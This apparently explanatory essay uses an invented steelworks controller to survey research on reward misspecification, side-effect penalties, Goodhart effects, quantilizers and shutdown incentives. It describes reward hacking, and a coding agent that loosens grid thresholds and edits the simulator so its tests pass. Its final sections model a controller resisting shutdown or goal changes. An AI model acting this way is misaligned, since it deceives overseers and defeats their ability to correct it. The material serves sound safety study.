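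The limit also has a weakness, because it applies only to the sensor reading, which is a proxy for the air that people breathe. If the sensor hangs in a draught and reads half the true level, the controller can run at $p = 80$ with 40 ppm in the hall, making 13 more units than it could with an accurate sensor. A controller that could also steer the airflow would have an incentive to blow fresh air over the sensor.

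The engineers might also reward the fans directly, because fans keep the air clean. Suppose the objective is $p + cv$. If $c$ is below 1, the controller still switches the fans off, and if $c$ is above 1, it runs them at full power and makes no steel. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight reward for a means can cause severe misalignment. In its example, reaching the final goal gives a large reward $M$, but the agent then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy adds a reward of $M/20$ for being at an intermediate goal, which is useful only as a step towards the final one. If the wait lasts 1,000 steps, the final goal yields only about $M/1000$ per step on average, so the agent gets more reward by staying at the intermediate goal forever.

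### Safety terms in learned controllers for chemical plants

Researchers who train controllers for chemical processes also have to choose between setting limits and penalising violations. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, note that some methods handle constraints separately from the reward, but that in practice researchers mostly add them to the reward as penalties. They do the same for a simulated reactor that makes polymer in batches. Its constraints include one on the adiabatic temperature, which is roughly how hot the contents would get if the cooling failed. Depending on the version, the reward favours more product, shorter batches or both. Every version also heavily penalises breaking a constraint, and applies smaller penalties for abrupt control changes and for straying from the temperature setpoint.

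Brandner and Lucia trained 288 agents to control the feed and cooling directly, and tested them on 50 batches. Only 58 agents finished every batch, and only two of those kept constraint violations below 5% of the states they passed through. The best one broke the constraints in 1.54% of states and was slower than a fixed recipe the researchers had tuned by hand. Brandner and Lucia attribute the poor performance to unstable training. The agents may never have learned to avoid the violations, so the result does not show that the penalty was too small.

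Agents that only adjusted the settings of a conventional recipe, such as how fast to increase the feed, did much better. They broke no constraints in the tests and finished batches more than an hour faster than the hand-tuned recipe. Both kinds of agent had penalties for violations in their rewards, so the improvement probably came from restricting what the agent could do. In the scenario's terms, this means a smaller set $A$ of possible actions.

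Model predictive control, by contrast, uses a model of the plant at each step to plan the next series of control moves, and accepts only plans whose predicted states satisfy every constraint. It rejects any plan with a predicted violation, however valuable the extra product would be. Brandner and Lucia's version planned 30 steps, or 15 minutes, ahead. But the constraints apply to the model's predictions, and the method can perform much worse when the model is wrong.

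*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) describes model predictive control as the prevailing industrial strategy for this kind of problem. It also reviews learning methods that fall between a fixed penalty and a hard limit. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training, raising it while the system exceeds the limit. At the invented steelworks with the doubled supply, such a method would raise $k$ from 1.11 towards 2.22. Constrained policy optimisation satisfies its constraints in expectation, which can be a weak guarantee. An average of 20 ppm allows 99 hours at 10 ppm followed by one hour at 1,010 ppm.

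Durkin and colleagues' own method leaves the trained controller unchanged and corrects its actions during operation. A neural network learns a penalty for each possible action in each state, and the system shifts the controller's choice towards a lower penalty. This avoids writing explicit constraints, but the protection depends on the learned penalty, which could omit the air supply just as the original objective did.

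*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the constraint into the way the system values states. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so enough steel can make up for some gas. This method instead uses

$$V(x) = \max\{\ell(x),\ \min\{u(x),\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\}\}$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The functions $\ell$ and $u$ encode which states the process has to reach and which it has to avoid. They bound the value of each state whatever comes later, so a long run of good production can't outweigh an entry into the forbidden region. The method gives a guarantee about the probability of reaching the target safely, so some chance of failure can remain. And somebody still has to put the gas-filled hall in the forbidden region.

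### Penalties for side effects that nobody listed

All of these methods require somebody to notice that the air supply matters. Side-effect penalties are an attempt to protect things that nobody thought to list, and they amount to a soft version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule that the robot should leave omitted attributes alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward as

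$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ is the price of deviating. They prefer a penalty to an outright ban on irreversible change, because a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette.

The baseline is hard to choose. If it is the starting state, the system has an incentive to stop changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent in a sushi restaurant that takes a dish off the conveyor belt to prevent a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo the good it has done. For example, an agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then puts the vase back because it would have broken if the agent had not acted.

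The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. On its own, it misses delayed effects, such as when the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare simulated futures after the action and after inaction.

Their measure of deviation is relative reachability. Let $R(x;y)$ be how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, with a value of 1 if it is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set $S$:

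$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

An earlier measure was based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. It gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, so an agent that had broken one vase received no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, because more states become unreachable.

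Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related method called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could go on to earn if it took action $a$ now, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The agent maximises

$$r(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

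so it pays for any action that greatly changes its ability to pursue other goals. Their example is a robotic factory assistant with a faulty objective. Expensive equipment can make many kinds of widget, so breaking it would interfere with many possible goals, probably including the one that the designers meant to specify. In small grid worlds, five random auxiliary functions were enough to produce the cautious behaviour they wanted.

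The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent that escaped being switched off would incur no penalty, because it could achieve more than if it were off. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same stepwise baseline but averages only the negative changes. This avoids penalizing the agent for improving things, but it removes the protection that Turner and colleagues wanted.

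Delayed effects remain a problem. In one of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, disabling the off-switch should incur a penalty of about 250 (before scaling). A version that looked only one step ahead gave a penalty of 1, and the agent disabled the switch. Their planning agents looked nine steps ahead. If a plant controller acted every 30 seconds, nine steps would cover four and a half minutes, but carbon monoxide can take hours to kill.

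At the steelworks, either penalty would depend on how the controller represents the plant. If its states include the crew, their deaths would make every state with a living crew unreachable, so the penalty for slowing the fans could be large. If its states include only temperatures, power and fan speeds, the penalty would be almost zero, because the controller can speed the fans up again at any time. The methods do not need a list of what people value, but they can protect only what the controller's model of the world includes.

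Once the fans have slowed, doing nothing means leaving them slow, so the stepwise baseline becomes a future in which the crew die. Attainable utility preservation penalises change in either direction, so a controller that predicted those deaths could incur a large penalty for speeding the fans up and saving the crew. Relative reachability would not penalise the rescue, because it counts only losses.

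Designers also have to choose $\lambda$, the weight on the penalty, which brings back the problem of deciding how much side effects should count against the task. With $\lambda$ above 1, Turner and colleagues' agents never reached their goal, because finishing the task ended the episode and left them unable to do anything else. With small values, the side effects returned. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, criticise the method because it offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$, gives no formal guarantee on how often violations occur, and requires computing the best achievable result for every auxiliary function. Their alternative raises the penalty after each observed bad outcome and lowers it after safe actions, which seems better suited to frequent small failures than to an accident that kills a crew the first time it happens.

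*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses harms that the designer can name. Its reward is the outcome minus $\beta$ times a harm rate, which compares the chosen action with a reference action. The reference action could come from existing practice, such as the fan settings that the steelworks' human operators used. The designer then doesn't have to define "doing nothing" for a controller that runs continuously, but still has to set $\beta$ and recognise bad air as a harm.

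*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes a more basic objection to attainable utility preservation: it protects the agent's own options. It protects the crew only to the extent that their deaths would reduce what the controller can do. The paper instead uses a gate that blocks actions according to the harm they would do to the people in the system's care. It also discusses Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal that no other goal should ever be able to overrule the system's function of avoiding such harm.

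In the invented plant, it matters a great deal whether production or safety comes first. The same paper describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the assigned task first and reduces side effects only within an allowed loss of performance. If the steelworks' owners allow a 10% loss of production, the controller can cut production to $p = 90$, which leaves 90 ppm in the hall. To reach 20 ppm, they would have to allow a loss of a third.

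## When a wrong objective leads to catastrophe and when it only disappoints

Most wrong objectives do little harm. As an example of reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues describe a system trained on a boat-racing game that ignored the track and spun in circles collecting power-ups. The only loss was a virtual race. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most published examples are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. The scenario therefore needs a reason why some wrong objectives would kill people.

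Their reason is that catastrophe usually requires competence. A humanoid robot running an untrained neural network will fall over and can do nothing else, good or bad, until somebody trains it. A superintelligent robot with the goal of maximising an arbitrary score for its camera images would do all it could to raise that score, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours.

A steelworks only partly fits this picture, because it is already dangerous. Even a controller with no competence, one that set the fans at random, would leave them too slow much of the time. But engineers would notice such a controller on its first day. A controller that slows the fans only when power is short needs a fairly good model of the plant, and it looks excellent until a shortage occurs.

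### Baseline value and orthogonal value

In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues propose a scale for how bad an outcome is. The scale's upper reference point is the baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$, which is how well things go by the designer's preferences if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that does worse than this has done harm, but the harm may be trivial, such as a broken vase.

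The lower reference point is the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$, the value of a world that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, it is the expected value of a sequence of states drawn independently of the designer's preferences, from the probability distribution with the shortest description as a computer program. Performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

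where $\eta$ runs from 0 to 1. At $\eta = 1$, the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. In a small grid world that they work out in full, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic.

The main example is the building game Minecraft, in which a player has spent a long time constructing a city. If a program fills each of the game's billion cells with a random block, the city is gone, which is terrible for the player but far from the worst case. Suppose the player has a phobia of spiders and would most hate a city in which every building looks like one. A malicious agent would build that city, but random blocks would almost never form it.

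Some features of the baseline did not result from anyone's effort. Marklund and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which the Earth has in the amount people want because people evolved here. An arbitrary atmosphere would probably be unbreathable, so people could lose a lot if an agent indifferent to air changed it.

At the steelworks, the degree of catastrophe, $\eta$, depends on how much of the world the analyst includes. If the environment is only the furnace hall, an arbitrary state of the hall would have the wrong gas, the wrong temperatures and no living crew, so an accident that killed everyone there would have an $\eta$ not far below 1. If the environment is the whole world, the same accident would have an $\eta$ very close to 0. The definition also averages over the designer's uncertainty, so a 1% chance of total ruin and a certain loss of 1% get the same $\eta$, although a plant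 manager would want to distinguish them.

### How much information a safe objective needs

The theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concerns the amount of information that designers would have to put into an objective to make it safe. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, meaning what the designer really wants, and $\hat r$ the proxy. The mutual information $I(r^*;\hat r)$ is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. If a very capable agent maximises the proxy and still performs at or above a safety threshold $V^{\dagger}$, then under the theorem's assumptions

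$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

- **$\bar V$** is the average true value that the agent reaches if it maximises an objective chosen with no information about the designer's preferences or the environment, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that value.
- **$p_{\text{att}}$**, the attainability, is the probability that a capable agent trying to bring about a particular outcome could do so, averaged over the environments it might be in. The theorem uses the most attainable outcome.
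- **$\mathrm{Bern}(x)$** is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, and $d_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures in bits how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and the second term is 0.01. The divergence is then

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits}$$

A safe objective needs at least 2.33 bits if the most attainable outcome is certain to be available, 233 bits if that outcome's attainability is 0.01, and about 2.3 million bits if its attainability is one in a million.

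A simplified version of their proof explains the multiplication. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, only 1% are safe, and each outcome is randomly assigned one of 100 colours. The environment will allow outcomes of only one colour, and the designer has to fix the proxy before finding out which. The agent then brings about the outcome the proxy ranks highest among those of the allowed colour. For this outcome to be safe half the time, instead of 1% of the time, the proxy has to contain information about the safety of the top-ranked outcome of every colour. This takes at least 2.33 bits per colour on average, or 233 bits in total. The designer has to supply information for all 100 colours, although the agent will use it for only one.

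A requirement of 2.3 million bits may not be prohibitive, since that is about 290 kilobytes, less than most phone photographs. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger figures by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The terabyte figure is the weak part of this estimate. It is the size of a complete record of everything that happens, and most of a terabyte of sensor logs has no bearing on whether anybody dies. The divergence measures a smaller quantity, roughly the information needed to narrow all possible outcomes down to a safe one. For the divergence to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the second term would have to fall from 0.01 to about $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

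Marklund and colleagues have also changed their minds about $\bar V$. In the later paper, they say that an early version of this one defined catastrophe by what a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They now call that definition problematic because it relies on non-obvious facts about the environment. The inequality doesn't depend on how catastrophe is defined, but a reader who prefers the newer definition would need a separate argument that performance below $V^{\dagger}$ is close to the orthogonal value.

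### An agent that reduces outages on a power grid

In their industrial example, a utility uses a coding agent to develop and maintain the software that manages its energy grid. The agent's objective depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing the tests.

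Suppose the grid used to have ten protective shutdowns a year and now has one uncontrolled blackout every five years. The count has fallen from ten a year to 0.2, which is a fiftyfold improvement as measured by the objective. For the first few years, the utility's managers would probably also consider it an improvement.

An incompetent agent could not have done this. As Marklund and colleagues point out, an agent that acted at random would hardly ever write a change that the utility accepted. The example also doesn't require a superintelligence, because any engineer at the utility could have thought of loosening the thresholds. The engineers didn't do it because they knew what the thresholds were for.

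The utility could forbid changes to the thresholds and the simulator once somebody had thought of them. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can rule out any particular failure after identifying it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. The theorem addresses this problem.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about any other. This is false at a steelworks, where an engineer who knows that 990 ppm of carbon monoxide is deadly on one day knows that it is deadly every day.

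Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly address it. They group outcomes into cells, assuming that all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and that rewards are independent across cells. The same bound then holds with the attainability of a cell in place of that of an outcome. They argue that grouping may hardly help. In a deterministic environment, if the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is no easier to reach than any one of them, and the requirement stays at 233 bits.

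But that is an extreme case, as they say themselves. If a cell contains 100 outcomes and each is independently attainable with probability 0.01, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%, and the requirement falls to 3.7 bits. A plant is probably closer to this case. The controller may be unable to produce exactly 1,503.2 tonnes, but it can nearly always find some way to make about 1,500 while keeping the air in the hall clean.

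The theorem also assumes that the designer writes the proxy using no knowledge of the environment beyond what their preferences already imply. This assumption is reasonable when the AI is a superintelligence that may discover actions nobody has imagined, but the steelworks' engineers built the plant and know which states it can reach. In the simplified proof, this means they know the colour and need only the 2.33 bits for that colour. The theorem is therefore much more worrying for the world-scale scenario than for the plant-scale one.

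A third assumption is that the agent knows the environment and finds the exact maximum of its objective. Real systems fall short of this, and Hägele and colleagues' measurements of incoherent behaviour suggest that some fall far short.

The theorem also requires the objective to be consequentialist, meaning that it scores outcomes and ignores how they came about, and to be fixed in advance rather than revised as the designer goes along. It does not cover objectives that score actions directly, which Marklund and colleagues call deontological. An example is rewarding the controller for choosing the settings a human operator would choose. A designer who gives up consequentialist objectives can no longer reward a result, such as a cure for cancer, without knowing how to achieve it. A steelworks would lose much less, because it doesn't need a new way to ventilate a hall. Marklund and colleagues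 leave open how the theorem applies to systems that developers train and then deploy with frozen parameters, since these may or may not behave as if they were still maximising something.

Even an objective that generalises well can be wrong about one case, and a strong optimiser may seek out that case. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching. People value the four possible switch configurations as follows:

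| Configuration | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's objective is right about three configurations out of four, yet it causes a crash every time. With ten switches there are 1,024 configurations, and an objective that was right about 99.9% of them could still cause a crash every time. Cross and colleagues prove that, if people regard no state as perfect, some proxy can be catastrophic while being wrong about only one state. The proof requires many more errors if people regard many states as perfect. If they regarded 900 of the 1,024 configurations as perfect, a proxy would have to be wrong about at least 901 configurations before every possible optimiser was sure to end in the worst state.

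These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that the proofs don't give the probability of training one. The proxy in their main proof, which they call unnatural, copies human values except for a thin spike at the worst possible state. The same result could probably arise in a more ordinary way. For example, a railway has little data on crashes, so an objective learned from normal operation might assign them almost any value.

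The size of the error matters as much as its location. If the agent at the junction valued a crash at 0.8, it would be badly wrong about crashes but would still send both trains straight. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a subtler harm from such an error. If the untrained system produces the bad result more often than the best one, and the proxy gives the bad result a mediocre score above the system's current average, learning can stall at the bad result. In a simulator, this wastes computing time, which is disappointing but not catastrophic.

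### Limited optimisation pressure

If competence is what makes a wrong objective dangerous, then less of it might be safer. Marklund and colleagues prove a result of this kind and name it Goldilocks' Law. They start from a distribution $P_0$ over the default policies, which are the best available to somebody who knows nothing about the particular environment. The agent then maximises the proxy but pays for moving away from $P_0$, measured by the KL divergence. Its probability of choosing option $a$ becomes proportional to

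$$P_0(a)\,e^{\lambda \hat r(a)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. With $\lambda = 0$ it behaves as before, and as $\lambda$ grows it concentrates on whatever the proxy scores highest. The theorem states that, however few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy within that limit and some pressure above zero at which the agent does better than the default. It requires only that some default policies turn out better than others.

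For example, in one version of the invented steelworks, the operators choose 60 units of production nine times in ten and 67 units almost all the rest of the time. Both levels keep the gas at about 20 ppm or below. Once in a million choices, somebody enters 99 units by mistake, which kills the crew. The proxy is production, and the true value is the same except that it is −1,000 if the crew die.

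| Pressure $\lambda$ | Chance of the lethal setting | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 60.7 |
| 0.15 | about 3 in 10,000 | 61.4 |
| 0.3 | about 7% | −6.5 |
| 1 | almost 100% | about −1,000 |

The best pressure is near 0.15, where the plant gains less than one unit and the lethal setting is already almost 300 times as common as under the operators. Doubling that pressure is catastrophic. If the owners counted the deaths at −1,000,000 instead, any pressure would make things worse. This doesn't contradict Goldilocks' Law, which guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, and tonnage need not be one. Marklund and colleagues prove the law with a proxy made of the true reward plus random noise.

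Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had already looked for this pattern in experiments. They wrote nine wrong proxies for the true reward in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. They then trained agents on these proxies, varying the size of the neural network, the training time, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned lower true reward, and in four of those five the drop was abrupt.

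In one traffic task, the agent controls a car joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys but reward the agent for average speed across all the cars. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger networks stop the car on the slip road so that the many cars on the motorway don't have to slow down. This raises the average speed, but the stopped car never finishes its journey.

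Testing only the smaller networks would have given no warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but each detector did little better than chance on at least one task. Checking that the proxy was correlated with the true reward, the usual reassurance, would also have failed, because in most of the cases they examined the correlation stayed positive while the true reward fell.

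The other four proxies were also wrong but did no such damage. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but measured true success by the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more. Even the five failures were mild compared with the steelworks scenario. The insulin agent, for instance, reduced the patient's risk of a dangerous drop in blood sugar but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more.

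Pan and colleagues tested small networks in simulators, and their results are now more than four years old. Later work on language models suggests a more gradual change. Cross and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2023), who found scaling laws for the loss from over-optimising a learned reward in models of the GPT-3 family. Developers have some chance of predicting a loss that follows a scaling law. It is hard to know which pattern a plant controller would follow, but a sudden change seems more likely in the invented steelworks, because the last few units of production cause most of the harm.

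### Proxies that designers can safely push

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe under any amount of pressure. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. In other words, some change that looks like an improvement is a deterioration.

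"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner asks only for the attic and the bedroom, this proxy for what the owner wants is unhackable, because the robot never prefers a worse result to a better one. If the owner asks only for the attic, the robot prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are together worth twice as much. Roughly, an objective can safely leave things out if their combined value is no greater than that of any single thing it includes. An objective that includes a tonne of steel and leaves out the crew fails this test badly, because the crew's lives are worth far more than the steel.

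"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy reward unhackable if improving it can never lower the true reward. If the system can choose any policy, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so scores all policies equally. But if the system has only a finite list of policies to choose from, some useful unhackable pair of rewards always exists. This is a reason to limit a plant's controller to a short list of approved operating modes.

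A hackable proxy can still be harmless. Suppose the steelworks approves three modes that produce 40, 60 and 67 units, and that after counting wear and air quality the owners value them at 30, 58 and 60. Ranking the modes by output gives the same order as the owners' values. But if the controller may alternate between modes, it could spend 90% of its time in the third and 10% in the first. This would produce 64.3 units, more than the second mode's 60, but its true value would be 57, less than the second mode's 58. The proxy is therefore hackable, although a controller that maximised it would stay in the third mode, which the owners like best. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative for reasons like this.

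*Correlated Proxies* uses a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the human operators are the reference, the test is whether the steelworks would have been better off without the controller. Marklund and colleagues point out that neither definition distinguishes a controller that is slightly worse from one that is catastrophic.

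### Bounded goals and quantilizers

Another way to try to limit the pressure is to give the AI a more limited goal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. Even after it has made them, the AI always has some reason to make a few more in case it has miscounted, because a sensible reasoner never becomes completely certain of a fact about the world. Asking for exactly a million does not help, since the AI could keep building better equipment to count them.

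The argument depends on the AI's objective having no penalty for effort. If the objective deducted 0.001 for each further action, the AI would stop once another recount could raise its chance of success by no more than 0.001. What the objective penalizes also matters. A penalty for using electricity would stop a steelworks controller from endlessly reweighing its steel, but it would also give the controller another reason to slow the fans.

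Bostrom also discusses satisficing, in which the AI looks for any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 95% chance of reaching the target. A terrible plan can meet this standard. If the target is the day's tonnage, a plan that reaches it by cutting off the hall's air qualifies just as well as one that reaches it by starting an hour earlier.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016, and Cross and colleagues recommend them as a direction for AI design. Quantilizers add a rule for choosing among good plans. The designer supplies a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as everything the human operators have done. The quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one of them at random, weighted by its probability in the base distribution. This makes any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was in that distribution.

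With $q = 0.1$ in the steelworks with three settings, the quantilizer chooses 67 units almost every time, and the chance of the lethal setting rises only from one in a million to one in 100,000. The average true value is about 67, compared with 61.4 for the best choice of $\lambda$. The quantilizer would never choose 99 units if the operators had never entered that setting.

A quantilizer can do no better than the best actions in its base distribution, so it will not discover a new way to make steel. Its guarantee also weakens over a series of separate decisions. Two decisions with $q = 0.1$ can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, and a controller that acts every 30 seconds makes 960 decisions in an eight-hour shift. The engineers could avoid this by having the quantilizer choose one plan for the whole shift, but it would then react more slowly.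 They also have to choose the base distribution well. If it consisted of random fan speeds, a large share of them would be lethal even before the quantilizer ranked them.

### Staying close to a base policy

Developers of language models more often use the KL penalty, the same device as in Goldilocks' Law. They train the model on a reward learned from human judgements and penalise it for moving far from the base model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when this fails. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

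Whether a wrong objective leads to catastrophe or only disappoints depends on how common very large errors in the reward are. Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, with the chance that an error exceeds $M$ falling as $1/M^2$. A policy that spends a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time on outcomes with errors above $M$ gains at least $\varepsilon M$ in proxy reward, and the KL divergence is at most $2\varepsilon \ln M$. With $M$ at a million and $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, the policy gains at least 1,000 with a KL divergence of at most about 0.04 bits. If the errors were light-tailed, with the chance falling as $e^{-M}$, the same gain would require more than 1,400 bits.

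With heavy-tailed errors, some policies can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model, with no improvement in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, meaning that all the apparent progress is worthless, whether or not anyone is harmed. They found that loosening the penalty for moving away from the base model does produce real gains when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value.

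A KL penalty can also permit disasters, because it limits how much a policy differs from the base policy on average. Suppose the base policy gasses the hall once in a trillion hours and the trained policy does so once in a thousand, which is about every six weeks. The divergence between them is about 0.03 bits, roughly the same as between a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and a fair coin. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could not have raised the frequency above once in 100 billion hours.

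Kwa and colleagues found that the tails of reward models for language were consistent with light-tailed errors, but warned that future sources of reward might differ. Light tails also seem likely for a reward based on tonnage if the tonnage is measured correctly, since furnaces with a fixed power supply can melt only so much scrap. But the controller receives its tonnage from a weighing system, and if a fault occasionally makes that system report a million tonnes, the furnaces' capacity no longer limits the errors in the reward.

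## Why the controller might resist being stopped

If somebody notices in time that the controller is slowing the fans, switching it off should save the crew. But a controller that plans ahead may have an instrumental incentive to prevent the shutdown. It receives no more reward once it is off, so it can score higher by staying on, even if survival isn't part of its objective.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will share certain tendencies. Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a chess robot that would resist being unplugged because it could then play no more chess. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

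In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes a similar argument about any agent whose goal extends into the future. But he dislikes Omohundro's word for these tendencies, "drives", because it suggests urges like those people feel and sometimes resist. For example, people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, and nobody would normally call that a drive.

### A controller with 1,000 hours to run

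Suppose a controller earns 1 unit of reward per hour and has 1,000 hours to run. There is a 0.3 chance that its operators will stop it for good at hour 100. If it does nothing about this, its expected score is

$$0.7 \times 1000 + 0.3 \times 100 = 730$$

If the controller can rule out the stop by giving up 5 units, it scores 995. A stop would lower its score by 900 units, so giving up 5 to prevent one is worthwhile if the probability that the operators intervene is above about 0.6%.

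Changing the controller's objective can lower its expected score on the present objective nearly as much as stopping it. Suppose that at hour 100 the operators might instead add a limit on gas, which would cut production by a third. The expected score on the present objective is then 910, so it is still worth giving up 5 points to keep that objective. The controller ranks its options by its present objective, even though it would do well by the new one if it had it.

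Bostrom considers the incentive to preserve one's goals more fundamental than survival, especially for software that can copy itself. If the operators replaced the controller with an exact duplicate, the duplicate would continue producing steel with the same goal, so the original would have no reason to interfere. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt the goal of keeping its promises if others could verify the change and would then make deals with it.

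The incentive to resist disappears if the objective covers only the current hour. A stop at hour 100 cannot affect the reward for hour 1, and even in the hour of the stop, the controller would have to give up 5 to gain at most 0.3. But such a controller would also have no reason to avoid wearing out a furnace lining that the plant will need next week.

Discounting the future is a less reliable way to keep the controller from resisting. Suppose the controller values each hour 2% less than the one before. At the start, preventing the stop is worth only about 2, so the controller doesn't try. Ten hours before the stop, preventing it is worth about 12, so the controller acts to prevent it.

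To resist being stopped, the controller also needs a model of the world that includes people's ability to stop it, and some action that would prevent them. If its model contains only temperatures, power and fan speeds, it cannot represent a supervisor walking towards the stop button. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say the argument depends on the system and its constraints, and deny that every capable AI must resist intervention.

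### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro expects almost every sufficiently powerful AI to resist being shut down. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a narrower claim about Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves between states by choosing actions and earns a reward that depends on the state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

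Suppose a controller can settle permanently in any of four states. Three are ways of running the plant, and the fourth is shutdown, which the controller can never leave. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of the 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. A controller that maximises its average reward over the long run would therefore avoid shutdown under the other 18. If there were 999 ways of running the plant, it would avoid shutdown under 99.9% of the assignments.

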